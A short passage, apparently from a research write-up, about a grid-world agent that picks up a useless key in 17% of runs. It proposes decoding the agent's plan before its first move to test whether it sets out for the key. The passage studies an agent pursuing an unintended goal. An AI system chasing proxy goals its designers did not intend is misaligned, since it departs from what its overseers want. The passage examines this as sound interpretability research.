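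A small version is possible in the grid world, where the agent picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. In those grids, 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key. The researchers decoded plans only in grids without keys, so they can't tell whether the agent set out to collect the key or drifted towards it once nearby. To find out, they could decode the plan before the agent's first move and check whether the planned route passes through the key's square. Their decoder is unreliable beyond a few moves, so the key would have to be close to the start.
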